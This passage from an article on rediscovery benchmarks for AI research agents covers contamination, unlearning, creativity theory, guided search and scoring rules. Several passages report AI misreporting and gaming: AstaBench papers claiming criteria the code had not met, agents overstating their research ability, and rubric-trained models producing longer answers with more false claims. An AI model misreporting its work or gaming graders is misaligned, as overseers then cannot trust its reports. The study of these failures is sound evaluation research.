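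Publishing the test can also shorten the time it stays useful. Du and Chung released their lists of sub-discoveries and all of Station's reports, and Wang and colleagues put the trees of their source papers online. This lets other researchers check the grading, but it gives future models several more copies of the answers, often in a clearer form than the original paper.

### Results that people published later

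One way to avoid contamination is to let the agents work first and compare their findings with papers published later. Du and Chung did this on a small scale with two additional questions that had no source paper.

The first concerned subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a preference to another through unrelated data. For example, a model may come to prefer cats after training on number sequences written by a model that prefers cats. The training method, LoRA, adds a small set of adjustable parameters to the model, and its rank determines how many. Station's agents found that the preference transferred best at intermediate ranks. They also traced the effect to a few directions of change in the model's early layers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reported both findings in *Subliminal learning is a LoRA artifact*, which came out after the knowledge cutoffs of the agents'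 models.

The second question was why models that interpret images sometimes describe things that aren't there. The agents found that halving the contribution of certain components in the last two layers raised correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. Another group independently published a similar technique and explanation after the cutoffs. In a test with 1,000 examples, the same model's accuracy rose by only 0.8 percentage points, although another model's rose by 12.7.

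These matches are better evidence against memorisation than anything from the three rediscovery tasks. But Du and Chung ran each question only once, then searched the agents' output for promising findings and looked for related work. With enough findings to choose from, some will resemble a later paper. Du and Chung had no list of targets in advance, so the matches don't give a success rate. Agreement with a later paper also doesn't prove that a finding is general. Follow-up work by Feng (2026) found that the advantage of intermediate ranks disappears when each rank has a suitable learning rate and enough data.

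A more systematic version would ask agents many questions, seal their answers, and have independent graders compare those answers a year later with what researchers had published since. This would avoid contamination, but the results would arrive too late to describe the newest models.

### Unpublished source papers

A shadow evaluation avoids the wait by using a paper that is not yet public. Kirgis and colleagues worked with the researchers who wrote two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Since the findings were neither online nor in the training data, the agents could have full web access and read earlier work as a human researcher would, without being able to look up the answer.

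Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents proposed research directions similar to those in the unpublished papers. Memory could explain such a similarity in FIRE-Bench or Station, but here it is more likely that the models can identify sensible directions from the question and the existing literature.

Even if a result is kept secret, another group may publish a similar one while the test is running, and an agent with web access could find it. The authors may have described their work in a talk or an earlier workshop paper. They may also have edited the manuscript with an AI assistant, and that text could enter later training data if the provider's rules allow it. Designers can ask the authors about all of this before the test starts.

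The larger drawback is that these tests are hard to run at scale. Each one needs authors who are willing to share unpublished work and spend days on grading, and Kirgis and colleagues managed only two. A paper also stops being suitable for new models once it is public, and one of the two came out soon after the experiments. The other was still private when they published their study, so they withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for that task, and outsiders could not check the grading. An unpublished paper may also be a less reliable answer key, because peer reviewers have not examined it.

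### Older training data and erased algorithms

A designer could use a model trained only on older text instead of looking for newer papers. Training data from before 2017 would not include the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers introduced that year. The designer could then test the model on the problem that the transformer solved. The same model would work for every later discovery, so the supply of test questions would be almost unlimited, and people would already know which discoveries had turned out to be important.

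Such a model is hard to build. Training a large one from scratch is expensive, and there is less old text to train it on, especially code. The developer would have to date every document correctly, and a web page from 2015 may contain a paragraph added in 2020. In later training stages, developers often use current models to write examples of good answers or tool use, which could carry newer knowledge into the old model. Without those stages, the model might be unable to run experiments at all, and its failure would then be weak evidence about whether a current agent could make the same discovery.

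A more practical option is for a developer to use modern methods to train a model only on data from before a recent date, such as the end of 2024. The developer could then give the model tests based on any paper from 2025 or later. This model would probably be weaker than the developer's best model, but much closer to it in ability than a model trained only on text from before 2017.

The third possibility, called unlearning, is to remove one piece of knowledge from an existing model. The developer trains the model further so that it no longer produces a particular algorithm, checks that the algorithm is gone, and then gives the model the problem that the algorithm solves. If the model comes up with the algorithm again, that might count as reinvention.

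Unlearning may hide the algorithm without removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied unlearning methods to a set of facts and then retrained the models on some of those facts. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on the other facts, so the models had kept much of the information. In a reinvention test, a long chain of reasoning might similarly bring back a hidden algorithm, which would look like a discovery.

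It is also hard to decide how much to erase. To remove SDPO, a developer would have to delete its name, formula and code, along with later work that builds on it, or parts of the answer would remain. But the model would need to keep GRPO and ordinary distillation to have the same background as Hübotter and colleagues, who started from both. Older algorithms are harder to erase because they appear in textbooks, exercises and many programs.

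Unlearning is therefore more useful for studying how models reconstruct ideas than for measuring whether they can do research. Testing an agent without internet access on a paper that was not public in any form when the model's training ended is a simpler and more trustworthy measure. If the agent needs to read the literature, unpublished papers are better still, provided their authors have time to grade the results.

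## Whether reaching a known result is discovery or guided search

When an agent reaches a published result that the designers of a rediscovery test withheld from it, people can still disagree about whether it made the discovery independently or only searched a small set of possibilities that the designers had chosen. The difference matters for predicting what the agent would do with a question that nobody has answered yet.

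### New to the thinker or new to history

The philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between two meanings of "novel" supports calling it discovery to reach a known result. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are novel and valuable. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, even if thousands of people have had it before. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before. A child who works out alone that the first n odd numbers add up to n² has had a P-creative idea, but not an H-creative one, because the result has been known for more than two thousand years.

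A rediscovery test can only measure P-creativity (producing something new to the agent), because the source paper already reported the result. Suppose an agent is run twice from the same starting point, once a week before the source paper appears and once a week after, with no access to the paper either time. Both runs could contain the same experiments and reach the same conclusion, yet only the earlier one would be H-creative (producing something new in history). A measure of research ability should give both runs the same score.

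The argument requires the result to be new to the agent, so contamination would defeat it. Even without contamination, it is hard to say what is new to a model trained on much of the published literature, because it may have been trained on every idea behind a finding but not on the finding itself. Boden's three forms of creativity help to sort such cases. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, exploratory creativity searches within an accepted way of thinking, and transformational creativity changes the way of thinking so that new ideas become possible. SDPO, the training method that InnovationEval withholds, is mostly combinational, since it joins distillation to a standard form of reinforcement learning. The U-shaped curve in *Lost in the Middle* came from exploration. No target in the main rediscovery tests clearly required transformational creativity, so even a perfect score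 would be little evidence that an agent is capable of it.

The requirement that an idea be valuable is harder to apply to a rediscovery test, because the source paper's authors and reviewers have already decided that the result is worth having. An agent working on an open question has to make that judgement itself.

### What the designers supply

The case for guided search starts with the designers, who choose a question they know has an answer. Most questions a researcher could ask are trivial, too vague or impossible to settle, and much of a researcher's skill lies in avoiding them. FIRE-Bench and ResearchGym both start from papers with a clear result, so an agent rarely uses its budget on a question that has no clear answer. An agent that suspects it is in such a test also has a reason to keep looking until it finds something.

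One reply is that human researchers often get their questions from other people too. A doctoral student who answers a supervisor's question has still made a discovery, although the supervisor deserves credit for the question. By this reasoning an agent's answer can also count as a discovery, but the test still doesn't show whether the agent can choose good questions, and there is some evidence that agents choose badly. Du and Chung asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 research proposals by Station's agents that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author rated 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5. That is one person's opinion on one task, and researchers may undervalue directions they did not take. But it suggests that a high rediscovery score would overstate what these agents could do if they chose their own questions.

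The designers also supply suitable data and a measure of success. FIRE-Bench agents, for example, are told which datasets to use and how to score the answers, but not how to design the experiment. On the planning task, Station's agents received a network that the designers knew contained plans. But the same materials do not lead every agent to the result. AI Scientist-v2 and Codex started with the same network and question, and on average recovered less than a fifth of the findings. Station's lead of more than 50 percentage points would be hard to explain if the starting point had revealed the answer.

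The third objection is that the agent is spared the dead ends of the original research. The source paper may have followed months of work on noisy datasets or on measures that showed nothing, and the agent receives only the materials that worked. The agent can still make its own mistakes. On the planning task, the comparison systems chose unsuitable things to probe for and never recovered. But an agent given one dataset and one measure has fewer ways to go wrong than one facing an open problem. Designers could restore some of the difficulty by adding datasets and measures that look relevant but lead nowhere, and by including questions to which the correct answer is that there is no effect.

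### BACON and Kepler's third law

Researchers had a similar argument decades ago about BACON, a series of much simpler programs that looked for laws in tables of numbers. Pat Langley began writing them in the late 1970s, and he, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow described them in the book *Scientific Discovery* (1987). BACON's best-known success was recovering Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to orbit (P).

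The program followed a few rules. If a quantity was the same in every row of the table, BACON reported a law. If two quantities rose together, it calculated their ratio. If one rose as the other fell, it calculated their product. Three imaginary planets show how these rules lead to the law:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
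| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides one by the other. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies them, which gives D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

Simon and his co-authors took such results as evidence that scientific discovery is a form of ordinary problem-solving. Qin and Simon (1990) later gave 14 students the figures for the real planets without telling them what the numbers meant, and four found the law.

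David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that the hard part of Kepler's work was deciding which quantities mattered and how to represent them. Kepler had to pick out distance and period from a mass of observations and from theories about geometry and musical harmony, while BACON received a table with just those two columns. They thought that if Kepler had started with such a table and known what kind of equation to look for, he might have needed only a few hours instead of thirteen years.

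The students' success fits this objection well, because a task that four of 14 students can complete in a laboratory must leave out most of what made the law hard to find. The search was also small, since a program that tried every product of powers of D and P with whole-number exponents from −3 to 3 would have only 48 combinations to check.

BACON's creators treated finding a law in existing data as one part of discovery, separate from finding a problem or designing an experiment, and had not presented the program as a model of everything Kepler did. In 1988 Kulkarni and Simon presented another program, KEKADA, which also chose experiments as it retraced Hans Krebs's work on how the body makes urea.

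The history also supports the critics less than it first seems to. Kepler knew the approximate distances and periods in 1596, when he published an incorrect rule connecting them, but he found the correct law only in 1618. So besides the two columns of data, he needed to look for the right kind of relationship, and BACON's rules led the program towards that kind from the start.

Present-day agents have to do more of the work than BACON did. In the *Lost in the Middle* task, the question names two quantities, position and accuracy, but the agent has to design and run the experiment that measures them. On Station's planning task, the agents also have to decide what to look for inside the network, which is close to the choice of representation that Chalmers and his co-authors thought was missing from BACON. Success on the planning task is therefore better evidence of discovery than success on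 a question that names both quantities.

### Results within easy reach

Earlier research can guide an agent as much as the designers do. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases, 179 with two discoverers and the rest with more. In his view, somebody is likely to make a discovery once enough knowledge has accumulated and enough people are interested.

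If that is true of a source paper's main result, an agent that reaches it has taken a step many researchers were ready to take. This would still be useful research, since much human research consists of such steps. But it would be weak evidence that the agent could find something most specialists would have missed.

Designers can check how close the field already was to a result by looking for other groups that published it independently at about the same time, or by asking specialists to predict the result before they see it. If most specialists predict it correctly, an agent could have guessed it too, so the designers should look closely at whether the agent's experiments support its conclusion.

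Whether two people made the same discovery depends on how precisely one describes their work. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, but they used different notation and reasoned differently about small quantities, so their work counts as one discovery under a broad description and two under a narrow one. Whether an agent's finding matches a published one also depends on how precisely one describes the two findings.

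A 2025 dispute shows how much of a result earlier work can supply. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues had found how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the result. The DNA needs tails from viruses that infect bacteria, and it can use those of many different viruses. The team asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system of language-model agents that propose and rank hypotheses, how the DNA spreads. Within about two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was the one the team had spent years establishing.

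*New Scientist* then reported that the system had received a 2023 paper in which the same team described the DNA taking tails from viruses. The remaining step was to realise that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species. Penadés accepted that the pieces were already in print and credited the system with putting them together. The system probably did combine ideas, but they were closely related. It also did none of the laboratory work that showed the hypothesis to be true.

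### Measuring guidance by varying it

Designers can measure how much guidance contributes by giving an agent the same problem several times with different amounts of help and comparing its scores. In principle, they could also measure the help directly. A hint that narrows 1,000 equally plausible experiments to 10 provides log(100)/log(1,000), or two thirds, of the information needed to identify the right one. But nobody can list all the plausible experiments in a real study, so designers have to rely on the change in the agent's score.

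The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark applies this approach to the nanoGPT speedrun. Zhao's team turned 19 successive improvements to the record into tasks. In each task, the agent receives the program that held the previous record and tries to make it faster. The agent's score is the share of the human speed-up it recovers.

The agent works either without a hint or with one or more descriptions of the improvement that people made. These descriptions can be pseudocode, ordinary prose or a short text in the style of a research paper. The experiments covered four models from late 2024 and early 2025, each in five scaffolds that organised the search differently.

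Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average. The table shows the results with hints, averaged over the five scaffolds.

| Model | Pseudocode | Prose description | Short paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41% | 20% | 16% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 7% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 9% | 18% | 23% |

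Pseudocode more than doubled o3-mini's score, so knowing the idea added at least 20 percentage points. Even with that outline of the code, o3-mini missed well over half of the speed-up. Its best result in any scaffold was 46%, with all three hints. For these models, much of the difficulty was in turning an idea into fast, working code, and being told the answer did not remove that difficulty.

A hint can also lower an agent's score. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and wrote faulty code. One of the 19 improvements relied on a software module that may have been too new for the models to know. When Zhao's team added the module's documentation, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10% to 6%. The difference between scores with and without a hint therefore depends both on how much of the answer the hint contains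 and on how well the agent can use it.

Each task normally starts from a program that people have already made to work well. Zhao's team also ran an experiment in which o3-mini built on its own earlier attempts, with all three hints each time. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up. On the second, it recovered about 20% starting from its own program, compared with 60% starting from the human one. On the third, it recovered nothing. This supports the objection about dead ends, because much of o3-mini's success on later tasks depended on people having completed the earlier steps properly.

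These models are now old, and the balance has probably shifted. In Prime Intellect's experiment on the same contest, Fable 5 recovered 82% of a different gap without seeing the record-holding code. For an agent that rarely fails at coding, the right hint could add far more than 20 points. Some of the speedrun improvements may also have been in the models' training data, which would raise the no-hint scores and make the hints look less useful.

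### Station's runs without a source paper

Station's runs on subliminal learning and image interpretation produced findings that resembled those of later human papers. The designers did not know these findings beforehand, so they could not have built the runs' starting points around them.

For subliminal learning, Du and Chung still gave the agents a working setup in which one model trains on another's output, a short summary of earlier research and some suggested directions, including testing how sensitive the effect is to the training settings. Rank is one of the main settings in LoRA, so an agent that followed this suggestion would soon have varied it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) also reported in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer is strongest at intermediate ranks, but anyone with this setup and these instructions could easily have found that pattern.

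Tracing the effect to a few directions in the early layers took more initiative, because the suggestions included looking for a mechanism but not where to look. Nief and colleagues found that a single direction was enough to reproduce most of the effect at ranks below 64.

The agents also reported a result that Nief and colleagues had not. At rank 128 the preference for cats failed to transfer, but it returned when the agents trained only the first 14 of the model's 28 layers. When Du and Chung repeated the experiment, the model named cats in 4.4% of its answers after training in all layers and in 30.2% after training in the early layers only, compared with 5.7% before training. For eagles, the figure rose from 2.8% to 64.8%, and three other animals showed smaller increases. Du and Chung know of no earlier report of this effect. If there is none, it is a small H-creative result and better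 evidence of discovery than the two matches.

The match on image interpretation is looser. Each layer of these models has an attention module, which gathers information from across the input, and a feed-forward module, which processes each position separately. In *FADE*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how the model LLaVA-1.5 answered 50 questions. On average, attention pushed towards the correct answer whether or not the model got the question right. The feed-forward modules in layers 16 to 22 pushed towards the correct answer on the 40 questions it got right, and away from it on the 10 it got wrong. They concluded that these modules bring in expectations learned from text, which can override what is in the image. To counter this in LLaVA-1.5, they reduced the output of the feed-forward module in layer 18 to 40% of its normal size.

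Station's agents had the same explanation and weakened the same kind of module, but they did so in different layers (the last two of 36), in a different model, and only while the model was reading its input.

Much of the principle was also available in advance. Guo and colleagues note that earlier studies had already attributed such models' mistakes to expectations learned from text, and those studies may have been in the training data of the agents' models. The agents were also instructed to find the components responsible and to try modifying them. With two main modules in each of 36 layers, an agent that changed one module at a time would have had 72 to choose from. That is a much smaller search than one that starts only from the question of why such models make mistakes.

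The number of published findings that could count as a match also matters. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) cites ten other works from 2026 on hidden transfer between models. When so many people are working on a question, a reasonable finding has a good chance of resembling something one of them publishes.

### When two searches agree on a disputed finding

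Feng and colleagues also showed that the finding about rank depended on how the experimenters had trained their models. Nief and colleagues had compared all the ranks at one learning rate, the setting that controls how much the model changes at each training step. In their results for one animal, the wolf, the model named wolves in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256.

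Feng and colleagues first reproduced the hump-shaped curve using the same learning rate for every rank. Lower ranks need a higher learning rate in this setup, and at the shared rate the lowest-rank models had barely shifted toward the preference. When Feng and colleagues then chose the best learning rate for each rank separately, the hump disappeared. Transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased.

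The amount of data also changed the result. With 25,800 training examples, a model trained with LoRA at rank 1 named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a model trained without LoRA, by adjusting all its parameters. With 500,000 examples, models picked up the preference strongly at every rank tested and also without LoRA. So subliminal learning doesn't depend on LoRA, contrary to the title of Nief and colleagues' paper.

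*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) supports the same conclusion. With 100,000 number sequences, the average gain in the log-probability of the target answer fell only from 3.87 at rank 8 to 3.42 at rank 256. The model and the measure differ from those of Nief and colleagues, so this is not a direct test of their result. Feng and colleagues did find a peak at an intermediate rank in a small network trained on handwritten digits, and suggest that the best rank depends on how complex the transferred trait is.

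Their results also suggest another explanation for the agents' repair at rank 128. They found that limiting how freely the model can change usually strengthens the transfer. For example, with a penalty on large changes, training at rank 256 transferred the preference about as well as training at rank 8 without a penalty. Training only half of the layers is also such a limit. Du and Chung suggest instead that changes in the later layers interfere with the transfer. Training only the later layers could help separate the two explanations, because it should also strengthen the transfer if the limit itself is what matters.

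Du and Chung do not give the learning rates their agents used, but a single rate for all ranks would explain why the agents saw the same curve as Nief and colleagues. In that case, the two searches agreed because both used a single rate, which produced the curve.

Agreement between two searches is strong evidence only if they could have gone wrong in different ways. Suppose each search has a 10% chance of reporting a particular false pattern. If the errors are independent, the chance that both report it is 1%. If half of the risk comes from a setting that both searches share, the chance is slightly over 5%. Because Station's agents and Nief and colleagues agree, a coding mistake or a lucky run is unlikely to explain the curve, but a poor learning rate still could if both used one.

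Human researchers can agree for the same reason. Feng and colleagues point out that two groups (Nief and colleagues, and Blank and colleagues) had found that subliminal learning does not occur when training adjusts all of a model's parameters. It does occur with much more data. A second search is therefore more informative if it uses a different model, a different amount of data and independently chosen settings.

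The match on rank is still evidence about the agents, because they ran a sensible experiment without access to the later paper and saw what a competent human group saw under similar conditions. Their work was P-creative and about as good as the published study, with the same weakness. An agent that tuned the learning rate for each rank would have done better research, but it would have missed the published finding and lost marks if Nief and colleagues' paper had been the answer key.

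## Scoring answers that are partly right

Most agents recover only part of a published result, and test designers score partial answers in different ways. Two sensible scoring rules can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

### Three agents under three rules

Suppose a source paper makes four claims about training models on the easiest examples first: this order raises accuracy, it helps small models most, it stops helping when there is plenty of data, and most of the benefit comes from the first tenth of training. On the main benchmark, accuracy rises from 60% to 68%.

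Agent A investigates the same question and makes five claims. Three match the first three published claims. The other two are that the new order makes training more stable, which is true but not in the paper, and that it makes training faster, which is false. Agent A's best model reaches 62%.

FIRE-Bench's rule gives A a precision of 3/5 (0.60) and a recall of 3/4 (0.75), which combine into an F1 of 0.67. Station's rule counts how many items on a fixed list appear in the report, so A scores 75% and its two extra claims have no effect. A's share of the gain is 2/8, or 25%.

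Agent B makes only two claims, both in the paper, and its model reaches 64% accuracy. Agent C claims only that the new order raises accuracy, but its model reaches 68%, the same as the paper's.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Claims that match | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
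| Sub-discoveries recovered | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Share of the gain recovered | 25% | 50% | 100% |

Station's rule ranks A first and C last, and the share of the gain reverses that order. F1 gives A and B the same score.

Precision rewards caution, because an agent that reports only what it is sure of makes few unmatched claims. Counting list items rewards breadth, because irrelevant claims aren't penalized. The share of the gain rewards performance, so C would get full marks even if it had no idea why its method worked. F1 is a compromise between caution and breadth, but it penalizes A's true claim about stability as much as its false one about speed. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) objects that grading against a fixed answer key "measures recovery rather than discovery".

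The choice of scoring rule also affects real rankings. Claude Code scored higher than Codex on FIRE-Bench entirely because of its precision, while Codex had slightly higher recall. If Wang and colleagues had counted only the published claims that each agent recovered, the two would have been nearly tied.

Judgments of written work can also differ from measured performance. *MLRC-Bench*, a set of seven machine learning competition tasks, found a mismatch between how innovative a language model considered the agents' methods and how well those methods performed. The best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry. Owen and Bye saw a similar mismatch in InnovationEval, and they write in the subtitle of their summary that AI cannot yet automate AI research but will claim otherwise.

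### Splitting one finding into three

In the example, each published claim is worth a quarter of the marks for recall. Suppose the designers split the claim that the new order raises accuracy into three, one each for small, medium and large models. The list now has six items, and the original claim accounts for half the marks. If A tested all three sizes, its recall rises from 75% to 83%. Recall for an agent that missed this finding but recovered the other three falls from 75% to 50%.

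FIRE-Bench's judge model also splits the agent's text into claims, so F1 depends on that split too. If the judge divides A's matching claim into the same three parts, A has five matches among seven claims and its F1 rises to 0.77. If the judge leaves that claim whole but divides A's false claim into three, A's F1 falls to 0.55.

Wang and colleagues give an example of this variation. A person split the agent's report on self-correction into five claims, while a program split it into four because it merged two statements about GPT-3.5-turbo.

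Du and Chung avoid this problem by fixing their lists before the runs, so the same weights apply to every system. But the weights still depend on how finely they divided each paper. The four overlapping items on probing make up more than a third of the planning list, and four items on the basic low-rank finding make up a third of the low-rank list. The table shows what happens if each of these groups counts as a single item, scored at the group's average.

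| Task | System | Published score | Score with the group counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Station | 75.8 | 67.0 |
| Planning | Best comparison system | 19.2 | 9.4 |
| Low-rank structure | Station | 70.4 | 60.5 |
| Low-rank structure | Best comparison system | 37.0 | 17.0 |

Without the overlapping items, all the scores fall, but Station's lead grows by about one point on planning and ten on low-rank structure. These items therefore don't explain Station's lead, since they raise the comparison systems' scores more than Station's.

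### The right direction and the wrong size

Agent A got the direction of the effect right but its size wrong. It found that the new order raised accuracy by two points, while the paper reported eight.

FIRE-Bench's judge has to decide whether each of the agent's claims follows from a published one. If the published claim is "accuracy rises by eight points", then "accuracy rises" follows from it, but "accuracy rises by two points" does not. A strict judge would therefore give an agent that measured a two-point rise more credit if it left out the number, which is a poor incentive for a researcher. A lenient judge might accept both versions.

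Most items on Station's list don't specify how large an effect must be. For example, one planning item requires evidence that an intervention changes the network's plan in the intended direction. Bush and colleagues' best interventions almost always worked, but the item sets no minimum success rate, so an agent whose intervention worked half the time could earn the same mark. However, if an item has several required parts, an answer that is missing one of them gets no credit for that item.

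The share of the gain depends entirely on size, so A gets a quarter of the credit for a quarter of the improvement.

Direction is also much easier to guess than size. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five language models to predict the effects of proposed changes to machine learning programs. The models saw the current code and its score, a description of the change and the altered code, but could not run any code. Across 269 changes to programs for eight competition tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction 82% of the time, and the weakest, Kimi K3, did so 69% of the time.

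The models predicted the size of changes less accurately. Opus 5.5's predictions shared about half of their variation with the measured changes (R² = 0.49). The model also tended to underestimate changes. When a score rose by two standard deviations, it typically predicted a rise of about 1.2 standard deviations.

Finding the correct direction of an effect is fairly weak evidence that an agent ran a good experiment, and finding the correct size is stronger evidence. Designers could score the two separately and accept any size within the range that repeated runs of the original experiment produce. For most source papers, establishing that range would require rerunning the experiment.

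### Credit for a correct guess

Of the 30 core questions in FIRE-Bench, 18 begin in a form that a yes or no could answer, such as whether the order of premises affects a model's reasoning, so an agent could guess. A bare "yes" would miss most of the detail in the published findings. But if the answer key has four claims and the guess matches one, precision is 1, recall is 0.25 and F1 is 40 on the 100-point scale, slightly above the 37.9 that OpenHands with GPT-5 averaged on real experiments.

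Someone who guessed correctly four times out of five under these conditions would average 32, about the same as OpenHands with o4-mini. This is only an illustration, because the number of claims varies between tasks, but it suggests that an agent could score in the thirties with little experimental skill. FIRE-Bench scores only conclusions, so a correct guess counts as much as a correct measurement.

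Guessing may matter more for newer models. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) asked models to pick which of two research ideas would work better. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance without special training. Bansal and colleagues set a different task, in which the models could see the code, so comparing the two results does not directly measure progress.

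A simple control would be to ask the agent's model for its conclusion before it runs any experiments, and score that answer the same way. The difference between that score and the final one would estimate how much the experiments added. This difference might be close to zero for a question with an obvious answer.

Under Du and Chung's rule, a claim earns no credit unless the report includes evidence for it. Their judge also gives no credit if the report contradicts the claim elsewhere, whereas F1 can give partial credit in that case. If an answer key has one claim, an agent that asserts both that claim and its opposite has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67.

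However, Station's judge is instructed to read only the report, the source paper and the task, so it cannot check whether the experiments described in the report took place or whether their numbers are right. Du and Chung tell Station's report writer to base every claim on the experimental records, but the scoring does not check whether it did.

*AstaBench* (2025), a collection of tests for scientific agents, indicates how much this could matter. Its grader examines an agent's paper, code and saved outputs separately. In 16% of cases, the paper suggested the agent had met a criterion, but the code or outputs showed it had not. A grader with only the paper would have given credit in these cases. The figure comes from different agents and tasks, so Station's rate could be higher or lower.

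### Report length

The agents in FIRE-Bench finish with a few paragraphs, while in the Station comparison, Station's report writer and AI Scientist-v2 had to produce at least 8,000 words and Codex was told to write about 8,000. A long report has room for many findings, and Station's scoring rule doesn't penalize extra ones. Length is unlikely to explain Station's lead, since all the systems had similar targets, but it could raise all of their scores. An agent limited to one page would have to choose which findings to report.

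Padding alone probably does not raise scores. In an experiment with 30 research reports, *RubricAtlas* (2026) found no detectable increase in scores after adding 40% irrelevant text or duplicating paragraphs, though the sample was only large enough to rule out effects of more than about three points. Deleting the passages that answered one question cut the score for that question by about two thirds.

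*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that longer answers to the same question scored higher, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But one group of writers averaged about 230 characters per answer and another about 520, and their mean scores were almost identical (0.875 and 0.868). The likely explanation is that longer answers to a given question cover more of what the grader is looking for, while a wordy style does not raise the score.

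Length becomes a bigger problem if developers train models to score well on such lists. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to satisfy lists of criteria for medical and scientific answers. About 90% of the weight in these lists rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. During training, the answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

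In the medical experiment with the stronger grader, judges who used the lists preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When judges from the same three model families rated overall quality without the lists, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

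Station's agents had no such training, so these results do not show that their reports contain more errors. The results are still relevant to future agents, because Wang and colleagues suggest using thousands of rediscovery tasks to train them. F1 would discourage long lists of claims better than Station's rule, but it would also train agents to leave out true findings that the source paper does not mention.

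### Checks on the judge models

Wang and colleagues tested how well their scoring program splits an agent's conclusions into atomic claims. A person and the program each split the same conclusions, and human annotators compared the two sets. On a third of the reference instances, the program had a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.89. They report these figures as evidence that their automatic scoring agrees well with human judgment, but the test left out the next step, in which the judge model decides whether the agent's claims match the published ones. An error in that step changes the score directly.

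One of the published examples also raises doubts about the splitting. The program left out the mild rebound that one agent had reported on the *Lost in the Middle* task, and listed a recommendation to put important content first. The annotators counted the rebound and the recommendation as a match and gave the program a perfect score. But the rebound is the part of the agent's answer that distinguishes a U-shaped curve from a steady decline, so the agent could lose credit when it is left out. Counting the omission as a miss would lower the program's F1 for this example from 1.00 to 0.67.

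Du and Chung checked the automatic grading against the judgments of an author of the planning paper, whom they do not name. This author graded six final reports, two each from Station, AI Scientist-v2 and Codex, without knowing which system had written them. With 11 items per report, this gave 66 yes-or-no judgments. The majority vote of three automatic judgments agreed with the author on 64 of them, or 97%.

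That is good agreement, even allowing for the many easy cases in which a weak report contained nothing relevant. Judging by the systems' average scores, about a third of the 66 answers were probably "yes". Two graders who each said "yes" at random a third of the time would agree on about 56% of answers. If the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would be roughly 90% to 99%. Judgments about the same report are probably related, so the true uncertainty is larger.

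The test used only one human grader, so it cannot show how often two experts would disagree. It also covered only the planning task, whose items are fairly concrete. Several items on the other two lists can be satisfied by "an equivalent test" or an equivalent mechanism, which gives the judge more discretion.

Averaging nine judgments per run reduces random variation in Station's scores, but it cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such mistakes are common. They examined about 53,000 cases in which a grading model gave credit that three stronger models unanimously rejected:

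| Type of mistake | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% |
| Treating something the answer left unstated as if it were there | 34.6% |
| Accepting a related idea or a vague match of topic | 29.4% |

The weaker of two grading models made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. Each type could affect a rediscovery test. For example, a judge that accepted evidence of planning in only one direction would give a mark for half of the finding about two-directional planning. Du and Chung instruct the judge not to do this, and their test with the human grader suggests that it mostly complied on this task.

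A model acting as judge might also favour text it wrote itself. GPT-5.5 wrote Station's final reports and graded them. But it also wrote Codex's reports, which scored far lower, so favouritism is unlikely to explain Station's lead. On FIRE-Bench, an OpenAI model graded three agents built on OpenAI models and one built on an Anthropic model, and the Anthropic-based agent came first.

Judging errors matter more when scores are close. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of the stronger models on about 93% of criteria. Errors on the remaining 7% or so could not produce Station's 42-point lead over the best comparison system, but they could produce a gap of a few points between two FIRE-Bench agents if one agent's writing style misled the judge more often.

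## Crediting valid answers that differ from the published one

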